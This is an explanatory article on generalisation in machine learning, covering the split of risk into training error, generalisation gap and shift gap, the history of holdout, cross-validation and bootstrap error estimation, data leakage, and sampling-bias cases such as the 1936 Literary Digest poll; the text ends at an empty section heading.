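# Generalisation to unseen data in machine learning, and how overfitting and biased samples undermine it

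## What generalisation means, and why future inputs cannot be observed

Generalisation is a machine learning model's ability to make good predictions on cases outside the examples it learned from. A learning program receives examples, usually pairs of an input and its correct answer (the label), and produces a model, a rule that predicts a label for any input. A spam filter learns from e-mails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a diagnostic model learns from scans labelled with a doctor's diagnosis. The people who build these systems already have the answers for their examples, so they need the model for e-mails and scans that have not arrived yet.

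A spam filter could be a lookup table that stores every training message with its label, returns the stored label when it meets the same message again, and otherwise guesses at random with equal odds. Unless one input occurs twice with different labels, the table makes no mistakes on the training examples, but it has learned nothing about spam. If a fraction $h$ of new messages is already in the table, it mislabels a fraction $(1-h)/2$ of all new messages. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, points out that a filter that records which of 100,000 dictionary words appear in a message has $2^{100{,}000}$ possible inputs. Mass mailings aside, $h$ is then close to zero and the table is wrong about half the time. Domingos also describes a worse classifier, which answers "spam" only when a message exactly matches a stored spam message. It gets every training example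 right but misses every new piece of spam, even if all the training labels are correct.

*Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, makes the same point with two students. One memorises the answers to past exam papers. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns and scores 90% on old and new questions alike. If the exam only reuses old questions, the memoriser wins with 100%. If it also includes new questions with two possible answers each, and she guesses those, more than four in five questions must be old for her to score higher. Fitting the examples cannot be the whole aim, since a program can do it perfectly and still be useless on anything new.

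### Loss, risk and the two gaps

A model $f$ takes an input $x$ and outputs a prediction $f(x)$ of its label $y$. A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. When the label is a quantity such as a price, people often use the squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

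The training error, or empirical risk, is the average loss on the $n$ examples in the training sample $S$:

$$R_S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh case from a stated distribution $P$, where a distribution specifies how often each combination of input and label occurs:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

One can think of it as the average loss over an endless stream of new cases from the same source. The term for it is "generalization error" in the textbook chapter and "true risk" in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026).

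The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption links training cases to future ones by treating them all as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Ten scans of the same patient are not independent, because the first reveals a lot about the other nine. Boston University's course notes *Generalization* call the unchanging distribution a contract, and list a new sensor, a new year and a new population among the things that void it.

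Even when the assumption holds, training error tends to be lower than population risk. If someone fixed the model before looking at the sample, its average loss on the sample would be an unbiased estimate of its population risk. But the training program picks the model for doing well on those same examples, which biases the estimate downwards. The difference $R_P(f)-R_S(f)$ is the generalisation gap.

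A further difference opens up when the cases met in use follow some other distribution, $Q$. The shift gap is $R_Q(f)-R_P(f)$, the risk in use minus the risk on the distribution that supplied the sample. Put together:

$$R_Q(f)=R_S(f)+\big[R_P(f)-R_S(f)\big]+\big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big]$$

**risk in use = training error + generalisation gap + shift gap**

This holds for any model and any pair of distributions, because the added quantities cancel. It is useful because it separates two failures that look alike from outside. Overfitting, fitting accidents of the sample in a way that makes predictions on new cases worse, enlarges the generalisation gap. Sampling bias, a systematic difference between the cases collected and the cases the model will face, enlarges the shift gap.

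In an invented example, a team trains a model on 10,000 chest X-rays from one hospital, and the model misreads 200 of them, a training error of 2%. It would misread 7% of new X-rays from the same hospital, so the generalisation gap is 5 points. At a second hospital, which has an older machine and sicker patients, it misreads 16%, so the shift gap is 9 points (2 + 5 + 9 = 16). If the team simplifies the model so that training error rises to 4% and the generalisation gap falls to 2 points, and the shift gap stays the same, the error at the second hospital falls only to 15%. If the team instead collects X-rays that better match the second hospital's patients, and this cuts the shift gap to 1 point without changing the other terms, the error falls to 8%. The shift gap can also be negative, when the cases in use are easier than the ones collected.

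A large generalisation gap does not by itself prove overfitting. In an example from Domingos, a learner overfits by returning a classifier with 100% accuracy on the training data and 50% on new data, when it could have returned one with 75% on both. But a model with no training error and a 5% population risk is better than one with 8% training error and a 9% population risk, although its gap is five times as wide. Formánek (2025), in *Generalization (or Overfitting)*, collects six meanings of "overfitting" from the statistics and machine learning literature, one of which is fitting the training data exactly. By that definition, the model with the 5% risk is overfit even though it is the better choice.

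### Why nobody can compute either gap

Training error is a sum that a computer can calculate, but the other two terms contain $R_P$ and $R_Q$, which are averages over cases nobody has seen.

Checking every possible input is infeasible even for small images. There are $2^{784}$, or roughly $10^{236}$, black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a size that suits a single handwritten digit. Someone who had labelled a billion a second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4\times10^{26}$. Nearly all of the possible images are meaningless speckle, and population risk gives weight only to those that actually turn up, but working out the weights requires knowing $P$, and nobody knows $P$ for handwriting or chest X-rays. The Boston University notes measure the true error of some fitted curves on 2,000 fresh points per trial, but only because the data are synthetic, generated by adding random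 noise to a sine curve whose formula the notes supply.

The labels a learner has seen do not determine the labels of unseen inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with everything seen so far. For any unseen input and any label, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions give the input that label. Each label therefore has the same share of the remaining functions, $1/k$, as it had before the learner saw any data.

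Their example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered 0 to 18. The data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Most people would guess that $f(x)=x$, and so that $f(0)=0$. But the function $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations equally well and gives $f(0)=9$. About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible value of $f(0)$. A statistician who began by treating all functions as equally likely, and updated correctly on the three observations, would still give every value of $f(0)$ a probability of 1/19, and so, like a lookup table, would know only the observed values.

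So a learner that does better than the table must have some inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one function over another that fits the data equally well. The preference for $f(x)=x$ is an example. The counting argument belongs to the family of no free lunch theorems, and it does not show which bias the learner should have.

A team can keep some labelled examples out of training and use them only to estimate error. Since the model did not depend on this held-out set, its average loss there is a fair estimate of $R_P$, and subtracting the training error gives an estimate of the generalisation gap. The held-out set does not measure the shift gap. Held-out X-rays from the first hospital will show an error near 7% whether the error at the second hospital turns out to be 7% or 16%. A labelled batch from the second hospital would give an estimate of the shift gap for that hospital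 at that time, but would not cover the scanner it buys next year. The cases that matter are still in the future when the test takes place, so some assumption has to connect them with the cases in hand. Without one, as the textbook chapter puts it, "we cannot say anything about generalization".

### Hume's problem of induction

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised this difficulty in 1748, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, when he asked what entitles us to expect that the next loaf of bread will nourish us. Loaves of that colour and consistency have done so before, but we cannot perceive what makes them nourishing. Hume considered two kinds of argument that might justify the expectation. A demonstrative argument, as in geometry, establishes only what cannot be denied without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of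 nature changes and trees flourish in December. An argument from experience also fails, because all such arguments depend on the assumption "that the future will resemble the past", and it is circular to defend that assumption by pointing out that the future has always resembled the past so far. Hume attributed the expectation to custom, a habit of mind not based on argument, but he did not conclude that people should give it up.

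Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the missing premise the Uniformity Principle and sorts replies to Hume by the step of his argument that each one rejects. Some replies try to prove only that the next loaf will probably nourish, which is less than Hume asked for. Learning theory similarly derives statements about the generalisation gap that hold with high probability, but it does so by assuming i.i.d. data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. Formánek observes that checks on unseen data also rest on assumptions. We can use a held-out set or a theorem to estimate or bound the generalisation gap once we assume that the future follows $P$, but Hume's question is what justifies that assumption.

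Not everyone agrees that learning is induction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls machine learning "in essence, automated induction" and adds that its practical success has not eliminated the philosophical problem. *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) objects that learning only selects a hypothesis to describe the training set, and that the inductive step comes later, when someone applies the hypothesis to the wider population. The distinction is logically fair, but selecting a hypothesis already determines what will be predicted for unseen inputs. Choosing $f(x)=x$ over the cubic, for example, fixes the prediction at $x=0$, where there are no data.

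### Is generalisation the central problem?

The textbook Dive into Deep Learning calls the discovery of patterns that generalise "the fundamental problem of machine learning", and arguably of all of statistics. Domingos argues that generalisation matters because an engineer who optimises a bridge or a timetable can usually evaluate the thing she wants to improve, but in machine learning she cannot and has to use training error as a substitute.

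Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental issue. He was puzzled that models do very well on hard tests, yet when asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who also does well after practising for only 100 will probably have the better career. This is an experienced researcher's judgement of the models of 2025, supported by an analogy and an anecdote.

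Seven months earlier, the researcher Shunyu Yao had argued nearly the reverse in *The Second Half*. He wrote that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) now works and generalises, so what to train AI to do, and how to measure real progress, matters more than how to train it. *The Second Half* cites a single recipe that handles software engineering, creative writing and olympiad mathematics. Whichever man is right about how well models generalise, choosing the objective remains a separate problem. The same loss function $\ell$ appears in every term of the identity, so a low risk in use does not show that the objective was well chosen. For example, a spam filter might err on 1% of messages, always by deleting a genuine one. Training error and both gaps may be tiny, but users will still switch the filter off, because the loss treated deleting a genuine message as no worse than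 letting an advertisement through.

Much of the claim that data collection is the harder part concerns the shift gap. Mindful Modeler's *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning*, an essay from a newsletter on statistics and machine learning, argues that generalisation from seen to unseen data of the same kind is too narrow a goal. People want generalisation from training to application, which requires more than splitting the data: they also have to describe how the data came about, look for selection biases, state assumptions about future cases, and monitor the model once it is running. Talking to Patel, Sutskever also put part of the blame on the choice of data. Companies must decide which tasks to use for reinforcement learning, and he suspected that they often take inspiration from the tests on which they want a new model to do well. Scores on those tests then rise faster than performance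 on the work that users bring.

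## 1931 to 1983: estimating error by holding data back

Educational psychologists were among the first to measure how much less accurate a fitted rule is on new cases. To predict pupils' performance, they combined several test scores in a weighted sum, choosing the weights by multiple regression, which minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual outcomes over the sample. They reported the multiple correlation $r$ between prediction and outcome, where 1 means perfect prediction. In 1931 Selmer Larson divided a sample of pupils at random, fitted the equation on one part and tested it on the other, where it predicted worse. Larson cared about this "shrinkage" because people ordinarily use a regression equation on "data other than those from which it was derived" (quoted in De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019, *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*).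 *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces the held-out set to this study.

Larson also drew conclusions from the size of the drop that Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, called "statistically reckless". They provoked Robert Wherry into deriving a correction in the same year. For $n$ pupils and $q$ predictors, the version that now carries Wherry's name estimates the squared correlation in the population as

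$$1-\frac{n-1}{n-q-1}\,(1-r^2)$$

With 50 pupils, 10 predictors and a reported correlation of 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.44. But Herzberg (1969), in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation*, points out that this estimates how well the best weights for the whole population would predict, and those weights are unknown. For weights fitted to the sample, Lord (1950) and Nicholson (1960) derived a formula that multiplies the subtracted term by a further $(n+q+1)/n$. This lowers the correlation to 0.14, which makes the equation nearly useless for prediction.

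Such formulas need assumptions that are often hard to satisfy, so many investigators used a second sample instead. At a symposium published in 1951, Charles Mosier insisted that weights fitted to one sample must be tested on an independent one. He proposed also fitting on the second half of the data and testing on the first, to avoid wasting half the data. Edward Cureton told the same symposium that least squares "over-fits" because "it fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data".

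The practice reached machine learning through pattern recognition. Highleyman's *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) describes an experimenter who designs a machine with one set of sample patterns, tests it on a different set, and uses the proportion it misreads to estimate its error probability. Highleyman also asked how good that estimate is. If the test patterns are $m$ independent draws and the true error rate is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. For a machine that misreads 10% of patterns, 200 test patterns give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and 800 give half that.

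Highleyman also worked out how to divide a fixed number of patterns between design and testing, and concluded that the test set should never be smaller than the design set. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* now give 80% for training as a typical choice, but state that there is "no real justification for using any fixed set of percentages". A tenth of a million patterns is plenty for a test, but a tenth of 100 is only ten, so the estimated error rate can only move in steps of 10 percentage points.

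### Why training error is too low, and by how much

A regression line always fits its training data at least as well as a constant prediction, even if the data are pure noise, because the fitting program can set the slope to zero. Some other slope almost always fits the noise slightly better. Schmidt (2025), in *Testing for Overfitting*, points out that the law of large numbers does not directly justify using training error to estimate error on new data, because the law applies to a fixed model and a fitted model changes with its sample.

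For squared loss there is an exact expression for the bias. Keep the same $n$ inputs, and suppose that each gets a fresh label $y_i'$ from the same source as the original label $y_i$. Write $\hat y_i$ for the model's prediction at input $i$. When one expands $(y_i'-\hat y_i)^2$ and $(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$ and takes averages, the squared terms match and only the cross terms differ. The original label helped to determine $\hat y_i$, so the two tend to move together, while the fresh label had no influence on it. The result is

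$$\text{expected error on fresh labels}-\text{expected training error}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,\,y_i)$$

*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) credits Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, with the name "optimism" for the gap between training and test error. For squared error, with fresh test labels at the training inputs, the expected optimism is twice the average covariance between each prediction and the training label at its input. This covariance measures how closely the prediction follows that label, including its noise, and is zero for a prediction fixed in advance. A lookup table has $\hat y_i=y_i$, so with noise variance $\sigma^2$ its optimism is $2\sigma^2$. Its training error is zero, and its expected error on a fresh label is $2\sigma^2$ because the noise in the fresh label and the noise in the stored label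 each contribute $\sigma^2$.

Linear regression with $d$ coefficients lies between these extremes. If the noise is independent with the same variance everywhere, the covariances add up to $d\sigma^2$, and the optimism is $2d\sigma^2/n$. With $n=50$, $d=10$, $\sigma^2=1$ and a true relation that is linear, the optimism is $2\times10\times1/50=0.4$. The expected training error is 0.8 and the expected error on fresh labels is 1.2, whereas the true coefficients would give an expected error of 1.0 on both. Fitting the noise lowers the training error by 0.2, and the resulting errors in the coefficients raise the error on fresh labels by 0.2.

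New cases usually have new inputs as well as new labels, which raises the average risk slightly. For normally distributed inputs, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give the increase as $\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{d+1}{n-d-1}$, or about 0.06 here. The average population risk is therefore 1.26, and the average generalisation gap is 0.46.

### Adding the correction back: Cp and Akaike's criterion

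Once the optimism has a formula, one can add it to the training error and do without a held-out set. Colin Mallows proposed this for linear regression in 1973. In the form that Bates and colleagues use, with $\hat\sigma^2$ as an estimate of the noise variance,

$$C_p=\text{training error}+\frac{2d\hat\sigma^2}{n}$$

In the example, $C_p$ is $0.8+0.4=1.2$. Adding ten more predictors that have nothing to do with the label lowers the expected training error to 0.6 but doubles the correction to 0.8, so $C_p$ rises to 1.4. An analyst who compares the two equations by $C_p$ will tend to keep the shorter one. The idea was not entirely new, because if $\hat\sigma^2$ comes from the same regression, $C_p$ equals $\hat\sigma^2(1+d/n)$, which is the squared error inside Lord and Nicholson's correction for test scores.

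Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, also from 1973, extends the correction to any model that assigns probabilities to the data and is fitted by maximum likelihood, meaning that its parameters make the observed data as probable as possible. If $L$ is that maximum probability (or probability density) and $d$ the number of parameters, then

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\log L+2d$$

and the model with the lowest value wins. For a linear regression with normal noise of known variance, $-2\log L$ is the sum of squared errors divided by $\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The ten-coefficient equation then scores $40+20=60$ on average and the twenty-coefficient one $30+40=70$, the same ranking as $C_p$ gives. But Akaike's criterion also works for a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes or no answer and has no squared error to correct.

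Both methods need only one fit per model, which mattered in 1973, but they also need an accurate count of the parameters. An analyst who searches through 5,000 predictors and keeps the ten that fit best has used the labels to choose the predictors as well as to fit their coefficients, so the true covariance is far larger than $10\sigma^2$. For a procedure with many hidden choices, an accurate count may not be available.

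### Cross-validation

Holding data back requires no parameter count, but it leaves fewer cases for training. In 1968 Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey described a way to use every case for both training and testing: set one case aside, fit the model to the rest, test it on the missing case, and repeat for every case. In a passage that Stone reprints, they wrote that this "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone went further and used the same score both to choose between predictors and to assess them. Seymour Geisser arrived at the method at the same time, and Christensen and Johnson (2008), in *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser*, credit him and Stone with inventing it independently. Geisser called it "predictive sample reuse" in his 1975 paper.

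The version most people use today, $K$-fold cross-validation, goes as follows:

1. Shuffle the $n$ cases and divide them into $K$ equal parts, called folds.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model from scratch on the other $K-1$ folds.
3. Predict the label of every case in the first fold and record each loss.
4. Do the same with each of the other folds, so that every case receives one prediction from a model that never saw it.
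5. Average the $n$ losses.

If $\hat f^{(-k(i))}$ is the model fitted without the fold that contains case $i$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\hat f^{(-k(i))}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Setting $K=n$ gives Mosteller and Tukey's procedure, now called leave-one-out. After cross-validation, the analyst normally fits a final model to all $n$ cases and reports the cross-validation score as that model's error.

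Each fold's model learns from fewer cases than the final one, so the estimated error tends to be a little too high. Stone thought this conservatism was a minor drawback compared with the gain in realism. In the regression with ten coefficients and normal inputs, one can calculate the overestimate exactly.

| Folds | Cases used in each fit | Expected cross-validation score | Average risk of the final model |
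|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1.71 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 40 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 49 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Using two folds, as Mosier proposed, badly overestimates the error here. Using ten gives a close estimate with 10 fits, while leave-one-out needs 50 unless there is a shortcut. Linear regression has one that needs only a single fit.

Using cross-validation to choose a model reintroduces a milder form of the original problem. If an analyst tests 20 settings of a learning program and picks the one with the lowest error, that setting's advantage is partly luck, so its score underestimates its future error. Schmidt observes that tuning on held-out data has the same logical fault as judging a model on its training data. The same thing happens more slowly when a whole field reuses one public test set.

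Stone already had a solution, a "two-deep" analysis that repeats the entire choice of setting inside each outer fold. With ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 20 settings, each outer fold needs 200 fits to choose a setting and one more to apply it, or 2,010 fits in total. The University of Edinburgh notes call careful cross-validation of this kind "a confusing and costly mess" and advise beginners to find a bigger dataset. They will then have enough data for three separate parts: a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing, and a test set that stays unused until the end.

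Cross-validation is also better at finding a model that predicts well than at finding the true one. Lei reviews results from the 1990s showing that, even in simple linear regression, leave-one-out and ordinary $K$-fold cross-validation can keep picking a model with an unnecessary coefficient, however large the sample grows. The extra coefficient adds so little prediction error that the scores cannot reliably distinguish this model from the true one. This hardly matters for prediction, but it matters to a scientist who interprets the chosen variables as causes. One common remedy is to choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best.

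### Efron's bootstrap

Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 as a general way to measure uncertainty, and in 1983 applied it to prediction error. The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population. A computer draws $n$ cases from the sample with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all, and fits a model to this resample. The model's error on the original sample minus its error on the resample estimates the optimism of the training error. The computer averages this difference over perhaps 200 resamples and adds the result to the ordinary training error.

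This first version underestimates error because the two sets overlap. A given case appears in a resample with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 0.632 for all but tiny samples. If labels are assigned by coin toss, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training case has a true error of 50%. But its training set contains about 63.2% of the original cases, and it gets those right, so the bootstrap estimate is half of the remaining 36.8%, or 18.4%.

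Testing each resampled model only on the cases that its resample missed removes the overlap and gives the correct 50%. For most learners, though, that score is too high, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. Efron's compromise, the .632 estimator, is a weighted average:

$$0.368\times\text{training error}+0.632\times\text{error on the missed cases}$$

A model with a training error of 10% and an error of 25% on missed cases gets an estimated error of 19.5%. The copying classifier gets 31.6%, which is still far too low. In 1997 Efron and Robert Tibshirani published a version that gives the missed cases more weight when a model overfits heavily.

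### What cross-validation estimates

A hospital that has trained a diagnostic model wants to know that model's error. Bates and colleagues show that cross-validation is better at estimating the average error of the models that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same size. They prove this for linear regression fitted by least squares with normal noise. In that case, for given inputs, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of how much better or worse than average the trained model is. If two teams had the same inputs but separately drawn labels, each could therefore judge its own model just as well by the other's cross-validation score.

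This is because the score depends only on the residuals, the parts of the labels that the regression failed to fit, while the model's true error depends only on its coefficients. In this kind of regression, the residuals and coefficients are independent. The same result holds for $C_p$ and bootstrap estimates. Cross-validation is still useful to the hospital because a procedure with a low average error will usually produce a decent model, and a researcher comparing two learning programs wants the average anyway. A held-out set does estimate the error of one particular model, as long as nobody refits the model to all the data afterwards.

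A more practical problem is that the usual margin of error can be too narrow. It is calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the $n$ recorded losses by $\sqrt n$, which assumes that the losses are independent. This assumption is wrong because each case is used to test one model and to train the others. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide, so an error reported as 30% plus or minus 8 points should have been reported as 30% plus or minus 13 points.

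No simple correction is available, since Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that the variance of cross-validation cannot be estimated without bias from a single run. Bates and colleagues instead repeat the whole of cross-validation inside many subsamples and measure how far off its estimates are. This nested cross-validation gave roughly correct coverage in many of their experiments, but it requires fitting a great many models. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) aims to reduce this computation for one family of models. Lei surveys another line of work, in which researchers have proved that simple intervals become accurate in large samples if the learning program is stable, meaning that changing one training case barely changes its output. That accuracy can't be relied on with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors.

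### Leakage

All these methods assume that the held-out cases had no influence on the model. Leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use gets into training or evaluation. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman give the standard example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. There are 50 cases, half in each of two classes, and 5,000 random predictors unrelated to the classes, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. An analyst uses all 50 cases to pick the 100 predictors most correlated with the class labels, then cross-validates a classifier that copies the label of the nearest case. Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validation error was 3%.

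With only 50 cases, sizeable correlations arise by chance. About 2% of random predictors will have a correlation with the labels stronger than 0.33, positive or negative, and 2% of 5,000 is 100. The analyst has therefore kept the 100 predictors that by chance correlate most strongly with all 50 labels, including those of the cases that cross-validation is about to hold out. The held-out cases look easy to predict because their own labels helped to pick the predictors. The correct procedure is to select 100 of the 5,000 predictors afresh in every fold, using only the training cases. The estimate then returns to about 50%. Discarding predictors without looking at the labels, for instance those that hardly vary, would not have caused the error.

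Mistakes of this kind are common in published science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The May 2024 update of their list, on the website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, has 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. These totals do not measure how common leakage is across science, because they depend on which papers reviewers chose to check, and more than half of the growth could come from new reviews of old work. Where reviewers recorded how many papers they examined, the proportions vary widely. The table in the 2022 preprint lists problems in 62 of 62 papers in a radiology review, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology, and 11 of 58 in software engineering.

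Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. One is choosing predictors on the full dataset. Another is using a predictor that is a proxy for the outcome, such as the use of blood pressure drugs in a model meant to predict high blood pressure. They also re-examined papers on predicting civil war, in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, and found that the advantage almost disappeared once they corrected the errors.

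Kapoor and 18 other researchers followed this with *reforms* (2023), a checklist of 32 questions for authors, referees and journals. A checklist can prompt authors to explain how they split the data, but referees who see only the paper cannot verify that the code did the same. *Model validation in machine learning* (October 2026) gave further guidance for biomedical research, covering methods from simple hold-out splits to nested group cross-validation. Group cross-validation keeps all of a patient's records in the same fold. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising patients from its training data, which does not help it with new patients.

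## 1936 to 2010: biased samples and the attempts to correct them

Testing on held-out data cannot show that the whole dataset is unrepresentative, even when there is no leakage. Pollsters met this problem before computer scientists did. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, had correctly predicted every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by posting cards to voters and counting the replies. In 1936 it posted about ten million cards and got more than two million back. History Matters, a history website, gives the final count as 1,293,669 for Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas, and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine printed these figures "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". They gave Landon 370 of the 531 electoral votes, but he won only eight.

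Roosevelt took 62.5% of the two-party vote, but the poll had given him 42.9%, an error of 19.6 percentage points. A random sample of the same size would have had a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points.

### The mailing list or the missing replies

The usual explanation is that the magazine took most of its addresses from telephone directories and car registration lists. During the Depression these lists favoured richer people, who leaned Republican. George Gallup, whose much smaller poll had picked the winner, promoted this account for decades. *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) checked it against a Gallup survey from May 1937 that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* card, whether they had returned it and how they had voted.

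After adjusting the survey to match the known results, Lusinchi estimates that 56.6% of people on the mailing list favoured Roosevelt. By this estimate, the list accounts for 5.9 points of the error and non-response for the other 13.7. About 31% of Landon's supporters returned their cards, but only 18% of Roosevelt's did. This difference turned a 57–43 lead for Roosevelt on the mailing list into a 57–43 lead for Landon among the returned cards.

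The evidence is weak in places. Only 764 people in the survey recalled getting a card, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing a random sample. Lusinchi also had to assume that the correction for people who replied also fits those who didn't. Peverill Squire, who used the same survey in 1988, roughly attributed 11 points of the error to the list and 7 to non-response. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but both analyses imply that the poll would have picked Roosevelt if everyone who received a card had replied.

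The editors already knew that the replies could over-represent one party. In 1932 they had overruled their own figures for Massachusetts and Rhode Island because too few cards had come back from Democrats. In 1936 they thought the figures for the same two states were too favourable to Landon, but still expected him to carry both.

### Why a bigger sample does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of a sample mean. Take a population of $N$ people and let $G$ be the quantity of interest, for instance 1 for a Roosevelt voter and 0 for a Landon voter. Let $R$ be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, so that the average of $R$ is $f$, the fraction sampled. The sample mean of $G$ is the population average of $R\times G$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the population mean of $G$ leaves the covariance of $R$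 and $G$, divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Hence

$$\text{sample mean}-\text{population mean}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity. This is plain algebra, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct.

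Suppose $f$ is 1% and $\rho$ is 0.005. The square root is 9.95, and the error is about $0.05\sigma$, or 2.5 percentage points in a close two-way election. A random sample of $n$ people has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which equals $0.05\sigma$ when $n$ is about 400, so the biased sample is about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. The calculation depends on the fraction sampled, not the number of people, so the answer is the same for 10,000 people out of a million and for 2.3 million out of the American electorate.

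For the *Digest* poll, the formula gives a correlation of about −0.09 between returning a card and voting for Roosevelt, assuming people voted as their cards indicated. The 2.27 million cards gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of six voters would have given.

Random selection works because it keeps $\rho$ close to zero, typically around $1/\sqrt N$. For the 231.6 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, that is less than 0.0001. Meng compared a large survey from that year with the election result and found that $\rho$ was about −0.005 for Trump voters. If 1% of the electorate had selected themselves with that correlation, the estimate of Trump's vote share would be off by 2.5 percentage points, but the usual formula would give a margin of error below 0.1 points. Meng warned that the larger such a sample is, the more confident people become in a wrong estimate.

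The correlation cannot be estimated from the sample alone, because everyone in it has $R=1$. Meng could calculate it only because the true answer was known from the election result. Earlier elections or similar surveys can suggest a plausible range if people's willingness to respond has not changed much.

The same identity gives the shift gap. Let the population be all the cases that a model will meet in use, let $G$ be the loss of a fixed model on each case, and treat the collected cases as the distribution $P$. The sample mean is then $R_P$ and the population mean is $R_Q$, so

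$$R_Q-R_P=-\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

The gap is positive when the cases the model gets wrong are less likely to reach the team collecting the data. For a model that is wrong on 15% of all cases, $\sigma$ is about 0.36. If the team collects 1% of the cases, a correlation of only −0.0225 lowers the measured error to 7%, a shift gap of 8 points.

In spring 2021, two very large American surveys asked adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, collected about 75,000. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), by Valerie Bradley and colleagues, reports that by May their estimates were 17 and 14 percentage points too high, respectively. An error of 17 points is typical of a random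 sample of fewer than ten people. A panel of only about 1,000 people tracked the official figures well. The Facebook survey's organisers weighted the responses, but not by education or race, so any imbalance in those remained.

Surveys in other countries also got vaccination rates wrong. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a typical sample of 25,000 was off by 37 percentage points on average, and one with a typical sample of 2,700 was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for adults under 60 and finds a median error of 9.8 points. Seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated the rate, but most of the later ones overestimated it, so a correction based on the spring's errors would have made many of the autumn's estimates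 worse.

### Correcting for what the sample recorded, and for what it did not

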